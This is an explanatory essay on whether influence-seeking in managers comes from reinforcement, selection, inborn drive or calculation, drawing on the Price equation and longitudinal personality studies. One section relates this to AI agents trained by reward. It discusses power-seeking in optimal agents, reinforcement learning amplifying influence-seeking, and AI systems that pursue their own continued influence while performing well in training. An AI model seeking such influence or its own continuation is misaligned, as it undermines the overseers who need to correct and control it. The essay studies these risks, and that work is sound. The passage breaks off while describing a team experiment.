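# Why people in organizations accumulate influence: learning, selection or inborn drives, and what carries over to AI agents trained by reward

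## Three explanations and how to tell them apart

People who do well in organizations often end up with more influence than their work requires. In one form of this, which economists call empire-building, a manager adds staff or budget past the point where the additions help the employer. Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from, and the right remedy depends on the answer. If managers learn to build empires because bonuses reward it, a firm can change the bonuses. If the firm tends to promote empire-builders, it can change how it promotes. If nearly all new employees arrive with the motive, neither change will do much.

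A hypothetical manager takes over a 12-person claims department at an insurance company. After ten successful years, the department settles claims faster than any competitor. It also has 40 people, though about 25 could do the work, and a correspondingly large budget. The manager now has a vote on hiring and software in departments whose work has little to do with hers.

One explanation of her decade is that she learned to seek influence. In her second year she asked for two extra people, got them, met her targets and received a bonus. Later she talked her way onto a committee, and her next project was approved without opposition. Such moves kept being rewarded, so she made them more often, and now she asks for staff whether or not she needs them. A second explanation is selection. She has hardly changed, but the firm promoted her because at 28 she already wanted to chair meetings, passing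 over quieter people who would have run the same department with 25 staff. A third is that the drive is inborn. She wants status and control because humans in general do, perhaps because ancestors who had them left more descendants, and her job gave her the means to get them.

In all three accounts, influence-seeking means acting to gain or keep more control over people, resources or decisions than the present task needs. If a growing workload requires 13 more people and a manager hires 28, the first 13 hires are ordinary management and only the other 15 count as influence-seeking.

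The learning account explains influence by reinforcement, a change within one individual or system that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The promotion account explains it by selection, a change in who holds a position, caused by differences between people that existed beforehand. Selection includes self-selection, in which people put themselves forward. The last account explains it by a prior drive, a motive present before any experience in the organization. That motive could be an evolved wish for status or a taste for being in charge picked up at school, so evidence that a motive is older than the job does not show that it is inborn.

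These sources can work together, so the useful question is usually how much each one contributes. If everyone has an inborn drive for status but it is stronger in some people, promotion can favor those people, and a few well-rewarded years may then strengthen their drive further.

It is also possible that none of these explanations applies. The manager may expect a reorganization next spring and calculate that a department of 40 will survive cuts that would eliminate a department of 25. She needs no taste for control or habit of grabbing it to seek influence for this reason, and she should stop once she no longer expects the reorganization. This kind of calculation doesn't depend on human psychology either. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. In environments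 with certain symmetries, including many where something can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep a wide range of options available. An agent could therefore seek power without any human-like instinct for it. However, the theorem covers optimal behaviour, and an actual person or program may fall well short of that.

### Splitting the gap between managers and everyone else

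Suppose a survey finds that managers score higher on influence-seeking than the staff as a whole. That gap alone is compatible with every account above. A piece of algebra from evolutionary biology splits it in two. George Price, a chemist by training who turned to evolutionary theory in London, devised it to describe how the average of a trait changes from parents to offspring. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains, the two groups need not be generations, or even living things. They can just as well be a company's whole staff and the people it promotes from that staff, a year into their new jobs:

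change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

In this formula, z is an employee's score on the influence-seeking scale before promotion, and Δz is the change in that score over the following year. The variable w is 1 for employees who are promoted and 0 for the rest, so its average, w̄, is the share of staff whom the firm promotes. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of promotion and score, which is positive when the firm tends to promote high scorers. E is the average over all employees. The gap in average score between the new managers and the staff they came from equals the extent to which the firm promoted people who already scored high, plus the average change in those people's scores afterwards. Biologists call the covariance part selection and the remainder transmission, but for employees "within-person change" is a plainer name than transmission.

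Suppose a firm has 100 employees who average 50 on the scale, and it promotes ten of them. Those ten averaged 56 before promotion and average 60 a year later. The gap to explain is the 10 points between their later average and the original average of all 100 employees.

- **Selection.** The average of w times z over all 100 employees is 10 × 56/100 = 5.6. Subtracting w̄ times the average score, 0.1 × 50 = 5, leaves a covariance of 0.6. Dividing by w̄, which is 0.1, gives 6 points.
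- **Within-person change.** The ten rose by 4 points on average, so the average of wΔz over all 100 is 10 × 4/100 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.1 gives 4 points.

Price's equation isn't needed to find the difference between 50 and 56, and critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner grants that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing, but he defends it as a general definition of selection. The algebra does show that selection for a trait requires people to differ in that trait, which is easy to overlook. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates promotion to the trait. If all 100 employees score exactly 50, the variance is zero, and no promotion policy can select for ambition, however strongly it favors ambitious people.

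Six points of selection also do not show that the firm was looking for influence-seekers. It may have promoted its best salespeople, who happened to be ambitious as well. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, stress that a covariance records an association and that interpreting it causally requires assumptions from outside the equation. In small groups, the difference could also be due to luck. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for ten people chosen at random will be 6 or more points away from 50 about one time in twenty.

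The 4 points of within-person change are harder to interpret, because that term includes every change not due to selection. Reinforcement is one, but so are a year of ageing, new duties, a fresh calculation about the next reorganization, and a new manager's different reading of the same survey question. The equation also leaves out the people whom the firm passed over, because their w is zero and any change in them is multiplied by it. Okasha and Otsuka discuss the same problem in biology, where one can only guess what an organism without offspring would have passed on. Passed-over employees are easier to study because they still work at the firm. If the other 90 also rose by 3 points that year, only 1 of the 4 points is specific to the new managers. Even this comparison is imperfect, because being passed over may itself reduce someone's ambition.

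The equation also takes the starting average of 50 as given. Had the whole staff averaged 30, and the ten promoted employees 36 and later 40, it would have returned the same 6 and 4. A drive that raised everyone's score by 20 points would therefore change the starting average but neither term. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) makes the general point about subset selection, the picking of some members from a set. In its example, a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd. The survivors are faster on average, but the killing does not explain why the reindeer differed in speed to begin with, or why the wolverine caught the slow ones. Each round of subset selection also reduces variation. By the same logic, if promotion favours the ambitious at every level, candidates near the top will differ less in ambition, unless outside hires or changes within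 people bring new differences in.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers therefore need evidence beyond splitting the gap, and three kinds of study provide it. The first assigns a role, a win or power at random, so that the groups do not differ systematically beforehand. The second follows the same people from before promotion until well after it. The third offers people control that brings no material gain and observes whether they still want it.

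| If the source is | Chance decides who gets the role | Researchers measure people before and after promotion | Control brings no material gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Those who get the role and succeed in it come to seek more influence than those left out | Future managers start level with their colleagues and rise after promotion | People whose control has paid off before hold on to it for a time, then lose interest |
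| Selection | The two groups do not differ afterwards | Future managers score higher beforehand and then stay level | People who rose by promotion want control more than others do |
| Prior drive | Both groups seek influence from the start | Scores are high across the staff before anyone is promoted | Most people give something up for control, newcomers included |
| Calculation | Whoever holds the role seeks influence while it pays | Scores move up or down with the stakes | Nobody gives anything up |

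Random assignment is the most direct check on selection, because a lottery gives people roles regardless of what they were like beforehand. It is less decisive about reinforcement. If managers chosen by lot come to want more influence, something about the role changed them, but a role brings new information, duties and colleagues as well as rewards. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers need to compare people who do the same job but differ in success only by luck. Even then, an increase might come from an existing drive that had lacked an outlet. A plain lottery also cannot detect self-selection. For that, researchers have to compare people who volunteered for a role with people who received it without asking.

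Studies that follow real careers avoid the artificiality of a laboratory and can cover years. Their main difficulty is timing. An employee who expects a promotion may start acting like a manager months before it arrives, so a rise in such behavior just before the promotion could be preparation for the job or part of the reason for getting it. A gap between people that already exists at 25 also has earlier causes, since people are rewarded at school and in their first jobs. A firm that selects ambitious applicants may be hiring people whose ambition was reinforced elsewhere, so a finding of "selection" depends on when the measurements began.

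The case where control brings no material gain separates a taste for control from the expectation of gaining by it. It is also the only one of the three that can detect a drive everyone shares, because it does not rely on comparing people who rose with people who did not. But adult participants have had decades of experience in which control usually did bring material gains. Someone who gives up money in an experiment to keep a decision in her own hands may be acting on an inborn motive or an old habit, and because a single session is too short for a habit to fade, it is hard to tell which. The experimenter must also have removed every material gain from control, including any money participants save by avoiding other people's mistakes.

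### Why the answer matters for agents trained by reward

Developers of AI systems also use reward to shape behaviour. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. The result is a policy, a rule stored in the model that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a completion, the text it produces in reply. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, often after the model has learned to imitate worked examples. In a common version, the model produces several completions for the same prompt and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The model is then updated so that the completions that scored higher than the rest of their group become more probable. This process is repeated with new prompts.

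This is reinforcement in the sense defined above, a change within one system. But *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for it by treating the possible completions as the population, with w as a completion's probability after an update divided by its probability before. A flattering reply is just as flattering whichever version of the model produces it. So for any trait that can be read off the text, within-member change is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change in the trait's average. The same update is therefore reinforcement of the model and selection among its completions. The claims manager's learning could also be described this way, as competition among her habits. The closer counterpart of promotion is a developer's choice of which finished model to release.

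Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the actions, yet a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common. RL could therefore strengthen influence-seeking without anyone intending to reward it, as long as it already appears in some completions and those completions tend to score well.

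Those first appearances could come from pretraining, which is the closest thing a language model has to an inborn drive. The model learned from a great deal of text by and about people who competed for rank, though it has no ancestors who did. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested how much RL depends on what a model has already learned. They taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, by working backward, or by either method, and then applied RL on harder puzzles. The copies that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60% correct, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. The copies that knew both learned which method suited which puzzle and passed 95%. RL also improved the methods themselves, to a lesser degree, but the researchers saw no new ones emerge. They tested only one small model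 on artificial arithmetic, and much longer training may produce different results. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that RL amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining.

The lesson for machines depends on which explanation of the claims manager is right. If she learned to seek influence through reinforcement, the process requires nothing specifically human, and any system that earns reward in settings where control helps could develop the same way. Employees and AI models are similar enough that Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, cover both with one economic model, in which training on some situations shifts an agent's preferences and so changes its conduct in situations the training never included. Such spillover can also be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently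 beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas they had trained on. If firms mostly promote people who were already ambitious, the human evidence bears less on training and more on how developers choose between models. If the drive evolved, it would carry over only as far as human text transmits it.

Calculation would carry over to any system that can plan, which is partly why Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, could worry about influence-seeking machines without assuming that they resemble people. It is also hard to detect from good performance alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts an AI that pursues its own continued influence as an end with one that seeks influence as a means to some distant outcome. Either could do very well in training, because each has a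 reason to produce whatever behaviour keeps it in use. If influence stopped serving the distant outcome, the second would have reason to give it up, but the first would not.

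## German employees before and after they became managers

Germany's long-running Socio-Economic Panel surveys between 20,000 and 30,000 people every year and returns to the same people over time. *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) used it to compare 2,683 people who took up a leadership position, about 36% of them women, with 33,663 who did not. The study covered the period from five years before the promotion to five years after it.

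Well before their promotion, future leaders were more extraverted, open to new experiences, emotionally stable and conscientious than other employees. They were also more willing to take risks, trusted other people more, and felt more in control of their lives. With groups this large, a gap of only about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, so we can infer little about how much these differences matter from the fact that they exist.

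As the promotion approached, the future leaders gradually became more extraverted, more open and more willing to take risks, and their sense of control grew. These changes were largest among men.

After the promotion, much of this change reversed. The new leaders became less extraverted and less willing to take risks. They also became less conscientious, although conscientiousness had not risen beforehand. Their self-esteem increased. According to Adlershof's press text *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren* (roughly, "nobody is born to lead"), the traits that had risen returned to their starting level, while the gain in self-esteem lasted. The changes count against the idea that leaders are simply born, although the future leaders already stood out at the start of the period studied.

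### The rise before promotion

The changes on the way to promotion are hard to classify as either selection or change within the person. Suppose that employees average 50 on a scale of extraversion and stay there. The future managers among them score 53 five years before promotion, 56 on the eve of it, and 53 again five years later. Three research teams could study these same people and disagree:

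| First measurement | Last measurement | Selection | Within-person change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before | Eve of promotion | 3 points | +3 points |
| Eve of promotion | Five years after | 6 points | −3 points |
| Five years before | Five years after | 3 points | 0 points |

The first team would conclude that a management career makes people more outgoing, the second that it makes them less outgoing, and the third that it has no effect. All three would have applied the Price equation correctly. The three points that the managers gained before becoming managers count as change if the measurements start before that gain, and as selection if they start after it.

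The rise began before these employees became managers, but that doesn't show whether it was preparation for the job or part of the reason they got it. Asselmann and colleagues describe it as preparation. In Adlershof's *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, Asselmann also offers the opposite explanation: outgoing people who take risks are good at selling themselves, so they are more willing to take an executive job and more likely to get one.

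Reinforcement could produce the same curve, because most people gain some authority before they become managers. An employee may first run a project, then stand in for an absent boss, and each of these can bring praise or money long before the formal title. The learning would then begin before the official promotion and continue after it, and some of what looks like anticipation would be the effect of earlier rewards.

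Perhaps neither the prospect of the job nor the job itself changed anybody. People's moods and habits drift over the years. If firms tend to promote people during an outgoing spell, then averaging their careers around the date of promotion will show them becoming more outgoing beforehand and less so afterwards. A comparison with employees who were never promoted does not remove this effect, because their careers are not lined up around a high point. The lasting gain in self-esteem fits this account less well. A useful comparison group would be candidates who expected a promotion and narrowly missed it. If they became more outgoing too, the rise would look more like preparation.

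### Matched employees in the United States and Australia

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, compared new supervisors with similar employees who did not become supervisors, using an American and an Australian national survey with three waves each. The American waves were about ten years apart, starting in 1995, and the Australian waves were in 2005, 2009 and 2013. In each country, the new supervisors were people who supervised nobody at the first wave, supervised somebody by the second, and still did at the third.

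For the American comparison, the researchers used each person's age, gender, education, income and Big Five personality scores at the first wave. The Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use most, are extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. A statistical model used these data to estimate each person's probability of becoming a supervisor, called a propensity score. For each of the 90 new supervisors, a program then looked for up to two people with nearly the same score among the 313 who never supervised anyone, and found 161 in total. The same method in Australia matched 431 new supervisors with 818 employees.

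Of two people with the same propensity score, one may be older and the other better educated. Across whole groups, though, the nine characteristics should roughly balance, so they are unlikely to explain why the groups later diverge. Matching cannot do this for characteristics the researchers left out, such as how badly an employee wanted to run the department.

Conscientiousness was the only one of the five traits on which the groups diverged significantly. In the United States, the new supervisors became more conscientious while the matched employees stayed about level, and the difference in growth was 0.37 standard deviations. In Australia, both groups became more conscientious, but the new supervisors did so about twice as fast, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Both differences are too small to suggest that promotion makes careless people careful.

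The German leaders, by contrast, became less conscientious after promotion. Timing may explain part of the difference. The American and Australian promotions happened between the first and second waves, so the measured growth includes years in which the future supervisors were still ordinary employees. Timing can't explain all of it, because some of the American rise came after the second wave, when everyone in the promoted group was already supervising. The jobs also differed. The German study was about management positions, whereas the American study counted anyone who answered yes to "Do you supervise anyone on your main job?" as a leader, which would include a technician with one trainee.

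Li and colleagues also kept only supervisors who were still in the role at the third wave. If some new supervisors became careless and lost their posts, their absence would make the remaining group look more conscientious than new supervisors in general. Matching people at the first wave does not correct for departures years later. The American measure was also rough. It asked people to rate themselves on four words such as "organized" and "careless", and the answers were only loosely correlated. Because the results point in opposite directions, it would be unwise to conclude that being a manager raises or lowers conscientiousness.

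The studies are easier to reconcile on extraversion. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups, but if new managers become more outgoing for only a few years, surveys four or ten years apart could easily miss the change. They also found that people who became more conscientious between the first two waves were no more likely to be supervisors by the third. Change in anticipation of promotion therefore seems to be a bigger problem for extraversion and risk-taking than for conscientiousness.

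### Busier, older or rewarded

Even if people do change after promotion, reinforcement may not be the cause. A person with too much to do has to get organized whether or not anyone rewards it. The Australian survey asked people whether they had to work fast, had to work very intensely, and lacked the time to do everything in their jobs. These demands grew faster among the new supervisors. Once Li and colleagues included that growth in their model, becoming a supervisor no longer predicted any additional growth in conscientiousness. However, job demands and conscientiousness changed over the same years, so the model cannot establish which changed first.

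In Li and colleagues' theory, a leadership role comes with expectations, other people reward behaviour that meets them, and the behaviour gradually becomes a habit and then a trait. This process is reinforcement, but they measured workload, not the rewards.

These traits also change with age. The matched Australians became more conscientious without any promotion, at about half the rate of the new supervisors, so roughly half of the supervisors' growth would probably have happened anyway. Ageing may instead reduce traits closer to influence-seeking. *You're still so vain* followed people from age 18, when 486 took part, to age 41, when 237 did. Their narcissism fell by 0.79 standard deviations on average, and its leadership component fell by 0.67. The leadership component fell less among people in supervisory positions. A researcher who followed only the supervisors would have seen a decline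 and might have concluded that their jobs made them humbler. The comparison suggests instead that supervising slows the decline, or that people whose leadership component declined more slowly were more likely to become supervisors.

### Measuring the wish for power

None of the traits measured in the German or the matched studies is a wish for power. *Up to You and up to Them* measured that wish directly by asking management students how important it was to them to "be able to exert influence", and how far they agreed with the statement "I would like to be an executive with power over others". The German question about control concerns a person's own life, so someone with no interest in managing anybody could get the top score. Extraversion is not a much better substitute, because it combines social dominance with liveliness and sociability. Li and colleagues point out that power may strengthen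 dominance and weaken the other two. A new manager's extraversion score could therefore fall while she became more domineering.

The German employees' extraversion and risk-taking rose before they were promoted and fell afterward. If we still treat these traits as weak signs of influence-seeking, this pattern does not suggest that the desire for influence grows with success. Calculation would explain the pattern, because people have less reason to promote themselves once they have the job. A learned habit could also explain it, if self-promotion was no longer rewarded and the habit faded. The results are least consistent with a version of reinforcement in which a promotion lastingly strengthens all the behavior that preceded it.

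Researchers also cannot infer a wish for power from the fact that someone has it. In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova (2023) found that cynical people want power more than others do, mainly to protect themselves from being exploited. But among about 9,000 employees she followed for up to ten years, the more cynical were less likely to reach a leadership position. Some of the people who most want power are evidently bad at getting it, so promotion does not select for every form of the desire.

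Narcissism comes closer to the motive, since it goes with a need for status and a drive to get ahead. Wille, Hofmans and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the corporate ladder and within-person changes in narcissism*, measured it in Belgian students three months before they graduated in 1994, and again in 2009 and 2016. They calculated it from 13 parts of a long personality questionnaire; assertiveness, for instance, raised the score and modesty lowered it. They also recorded how far each graduate had risen on a five-step scale, with top management in a company of more than 250 employees as the highest step. Students with higher narcissism scores later rose further, which is evidence of selection. Over the full 22 years, people who rose further also tended to have a more upward trend in narcissism (a correlation of 0.35).

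The researchers had expected each success to increase later narcissism, but the order of events did not support this. The higher people had risen by 2009, the less their narcissism grew over the next seven years. That resembles the German pattern, in which traits rise as people move up and then ease off. However, the first two measurements were 15 years apart, so the data can't show whether a graduate promoted in 2001, for example, became more narcissistic before the promotion or because of it. Only 224 people continued from the 2009 round to the 2016 round.

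*Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) describes more recent work that measured the motive at much shorter intervals. The psychologists Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan surveyed 528 Canadian undergraduates three times, two weeks apart, and asked directly how much they wanted status. When students were more grandiose than usual, they wanted status more two weeks later. Students who believed they had status also tended to become more grandiose. Wille and colleagues had expected this self-reinforcing loop but did not find it. However, the student surveys covered only participants' own impressions of their standing over a month, with no promotion or new authority involved, and Jordan calls the findings preliminary.

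Morgan (2025) studied how the motivation to lead and people's view of themselves as leaders influence each other over time. Motivation to lead is closer to influence-seeking than extraversion is, though a person can want to lead a team without wanting more staff than the team needs. To detect influence-seeking in the claims manager, researchers would have to ask her about power every year and compare her hiring with her workload. The German results suggest starting at least five years before her promotion and asking the same questions of colleagues who hope for a promotion but never get one.

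## Personality in youth and power fourteen years later

The German surveys began five years before promotion, when some of the future managers had already received praise and bonuses for years. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, used personality questionnaires that people had filled in earlier in life, as undergraduates or MBA students at three universities. About 14 years later, the researchers asked how much power the same people had at work. The paper places the first measurement before participants entered the labour market, though many MBA students have already worked for a few years.

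The researchers mainly wanted to know whether disagreeableness, the low end of the Big Five trait of agreeableness, helps people gain power. Disagreeable people tend to be quarrelsome, cold, selfish and manipulative. The researchers preregistered both studies, meaning they filed their planned analysis in advance and so could not try several and report whichever worked.

The first study had 457 participants (Medical Xpress, *Being a selfish jerk doesn't get you ahead, research finds*, 2020), who reported their own power and rank and described the culture of their organizations. *Who Gets Ahead in the Workplace?* (Koldas, 2020) reports more than 650 participants across both studies, which leaves roughly 200 for the second. Co-workers in the second study also rated each participant's place in the hierarchy and conduct at work. Their ratings largely matched the participants' own, which is reassuring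 because people who think highly of themselves might exaggerate their rank.

In both studies, disagreeable people had neither more nor less power than agreeable people. This held for men and women, across ethnic groups, and even in organizations with a cut-throat culture. Extraverted people did have more power.

Such a null result rules out more when the study is larger. Among 457 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant, and among 200 people about 0.14. Disagreeableness may therefore bring a slight advantage or handicap that neither study could detect, but a large advantage would have shown up.

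Employers did not weed out disagreeable people either. Cameron Anderson, who led the research, considers this the bad news, because they can do serious damage once in charge.

### Why aggression brought no net advantage

The second study also examined how people got their power, distinguishing four kinds of behavior: intimidating others, building alliances with influential people, helping colleagues, and being good at the job. Disagreeable participants were more aggressive, which was associated with more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with less. These two effects appeared to cancel each other out.

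Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone one standard deviation more disagreeable than average is 0.4 standard deviations more aggressive and 0.5 less generous. Suppose also that each standard deviation of aggression adds 0.25 standard deviations of power when generosity stays the same, and each standard deviation of generosity adds 0.2 when aggression stays the same. Aggression then contributes 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the lack of generosity contributes −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. The two effects add up to zero, even though aggression by itself increases power.

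By the same reasoning, someone who frightened her rivals but looked after her allies would gain power without the offsetting loss, and she might score as only averagely disagreeable on a personality test. So the study provides no evidence that organizations select ruthless people, but it doesn't rule out that they reward some ruthless acts.

The evidence on conduct is weaker than the evidence on personality, because the researchers measured conduct and power at the same follow-up. People may become more domineering once their rank protects them from the consequences. Anderson also cautions that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics.

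Extraverts used all four kinds of conduct. Their success suggests that organizations select for assertiveness, although the sociable side of extraversion may also have helped. The University of Notre Dame's *A More Positive Path to Power* describes supporting work by Jia Hu and colleagues, who found that assertive people tend to emerge as leaders and that moderate assertiveness works best. Colleagues were more likely to welcome assertive people who wanted to help others succeed.

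### Narcissism and extraversion

Narcissism is a harder case because it combines assertiveness with traits few employers would want, such as entitlement and a readiness to exploit people. Among the Belgian students whom Wille and colleagues followed, the more narcissistic ones still rose further in their careers.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of many studies. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism had a correlation of 0.12 with being seen as a leader by others. Correcting for imprecise questionnaires and ratings raised the correlation to 0.16.

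To translate that into chances of promotion, suppose a firm with 100 employees promotes the ten who seem most like leaders, and both narcissism and seeming like a leader follow a bell curve. An employee whose narcissism is one standard deviation above average has about a 13% chance of promotion, nearly twice the chance of an employee equally far below average (about 7%). On a narcissism scale with a standard deviation of 10, the ten promoted employees would average 2.8 points more than the whole staff, less than half the 6 points due to selection in the earlier example of a firm that promotes ten people.

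Even this modest advantage seems to come from extraversion. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates at 0.33 with emerging as a leader. If narcissists emerged as leaders only because they were extraverted, we would expect narcissism to correlate with emergence at 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18, slightly above the actual 0.16. With extraversion held constant, the regression coefficient for narcissism is (0.16 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.55²) = −0.03, which does not differ significantly from zero.

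The same imaginary firm shows what these figures would mean for promotion:

| Trait | Link with emerging as a leader | Chance of promotion, one standard deviation above average | Chance of promotion, one standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 16% | 4% |
| Narcissism | 0.16 | 13% | 7% |
| Narcissism, among people of average extraversion | −0.03 | 8% | 9% |

A firm that selects for extraversion will therefore end up with somewhat more narcissistic managers, even if it has no preference for narcissists. Soubki and colleagues saw the same effect in their toy policy, where a trait spread because it tended to accompany the rewarded quality.

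Extraverts talk more and take charge more. A firm may be selecting for influence-seeking if it responds to their dominance, but not if it mistakes their talkativeness for leadership. Grijalva and colleagues could not tell which was happening.

Narcissism may also help less with promotion than the imaginary firm suggests. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and most studies of this kind had people hold a group discussion without an appointed leader and then collected ratings of who had led. Among working adults the corrected correlation was 0.12. The correlation may also weaken as people get to know each other. It was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the margins of error overlap. A narcissist might therefore do better in an interview with strangers than in a promotion round among people who have worked with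 her for years.

Once in charge, narcissists were on average neither better nor worse leaders than others (the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03). Narcissism correlated 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, but only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings. In six of the samples behind the 0.03 figure, with 1,713 people in total, supervisors gave the highest ratings to leaders with moderate narcissism, but the effect was small.

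### Psychopathic traits in men and women

In workplace research, psychopathy usually means traits well short of a clinical diagnosis. Iowa State University (2018) lists three: boldness (dominance over other people), disinhibition (impulsiveness) and meanness (a lack of empathy). Only meanness closely resembles disagreeableness, and boldness is closer to assertiveness.

Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring people to pursue a shared goal.

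These averages combine different results for men and women. In men, psychopathic tendencies had weak positive correlations with both becoming a leader and being an effective one. In women, they had almost no correlation with becoming a leader and a negative correlation with effectiveness. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, attribute this to a double standard that rewards men and punishes women for the same behaviour. That is plausible, since effectiveness was largely measured by other people's ratings. But men and women with the same psychopathy score may also behave differently, and a correlation with ratings cannot rule that out.

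Anderson and colleagues found no such difference between men and women for disagreeableness, so the men's slight advantage may come from boldness, which a disagreeableness score does not measure.

A large community survey supports the idea that boldness matters more than meanness. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, which covered 3,387 people, the number of leadership positions someone had held correlated 0.15 with fearless dominance (a measure of boldness), 0.09 with self-centred impulsivity and 0.05 with coldheartedness. Even that 0.05 may be due to boldness. Coldheartedness correlated 0.53 with fearless dominance, which by itself would produce a correlation of about 0.08 with leadership positions (0.53 × 0.15). Narcissism shows the same pattern, in that the unpleasant part of the trait adds nothing once the assertive part is controlled for.

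If firms promoted people strictly for the quality of their work, psychopathic traits should be a handicap. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) combined 166 samples totaling 49,350 people and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits performed their tasks substantially worse, did less to help colleagues and the organization beyond their formal duties, and behaved more harmfully. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues had earlier found only weak relationships in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*.

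Most of the relationships were stronger for secondary psychopathy than for primary psychopathy. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, describes the secondary form as impulsive and hostile, and the primary form as cold, fearless and dominant. The form that includes dominance is thus less damaging to performance, which may help explain how some people with psychopathic traits get promoted. Alternatively, those who decide on promotions may give too much weight to a bold manner and too little to the work. The two meta-analyses cannot settle this, because neither compares candidates' performance with decisions to promote them. Roth and Klehe also found that the relationships varied with hierarchical level, so a figure for employees in general may not hold for senior managers.

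### Measuring people before they have power

If current managers score higher on ruthlessness than other employees, the firm may have promoted ruthless people, or years of giving orders may have made its managers more ruthless.

Amari (2023), in *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, discusses several other reasons why correlations in leadership research can mislead. For example, a leader's style may affect how well followers perform, but their performance may also affect the leader's style. A factor the researchers left out may also influence both. Amari argues that researchers should not call such correlations "effects".

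The community survey is fully exposed to these problems, since holding several leadership positions could make a person bolder. Many of the narcissism figures come from group discussions, which are less exposed because students who have only just met have had no power over one another that could have made them narcissistic. However, these discussions show who makes a strong first impression rather than who gets promoted.

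Sitting leaders' narcissism scores may show a trace of selection, because people picked for a trait vary less in it. Grijalva and colleagues compared scores in samples of leaders with those in the questionnaire's manual and found that the leaders' variance was 97% as large. If a firm promoted one employee in ten and the correlation were 0.16, selection would reduce the variance by only about 2%. The comparison therefore fits weak selection for narcissism, and fits no selection almost as well, but it counts against strong selection.

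Anderson and colleagues studied real careers and measured personality first, so the job someone held at 36 could not have changed the answers she gave at 22. The link between extraversion and later power is therefore much better evidence of selection than a survey of current managers could provide. The lack of a link between disagreeableness and later power is likewise better evidence against selection for ruthlessness. Neither result shows whether power changed people afterwards.

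Even when personality is measured years before power, a third factor could cause both. A wealthy family, for example, might make a student more confident and also introduce her to future employers. Reinforcement could also explain part of the link. An outgoing graduate may speak up in her first meetings, get a good project as a result, and speak up more from then on. Her personality at 22 would then predict her power at 36 partly through learning.

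It is also unclear whether employers preferred outgoing candidates or outgoing people simply applied for more of the jobs that came with power.

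## Managers who volunteered and managers drawn by lot

To get a job with power, people usually have to put themselves forward, and then somebody else chooses among them. A firm that overrates outgoing candidates can change how it judges them, but that does little if its quieter employees never apply.

The effects of the two filters add up. Take the earlier firm, whose 100 employees average 50 on a scale of influence-seeking and whose ten new managers averaged 56 before their promotion. If 25 people applied for the ten posts and averaged 55, self-selection accounts for five of the six points and the firm's choice for one. If the applicants averaged 50, the same as the whole firm, the firm's choice accounts for all six. A list of promotions isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't show who applied.

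Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, studied the first filter alone by comparing managers who volunteered with managers drawn by lot. Their experiment involved 555 people, mostly graduate students, at the University of Essex.

### The team task

Each team consisted of a manager and two workers, who sat next to each other at separate computers. They had eight minutes, including two short breaks, to solve numerical, spatial and verbal problems. A correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost half a point. The team's final score was its lowest score on the three types of problem. A team with 12 numerical, 11 spatial and 4 verbal points scored 4, and solving another numerical problem would not have raised its score.

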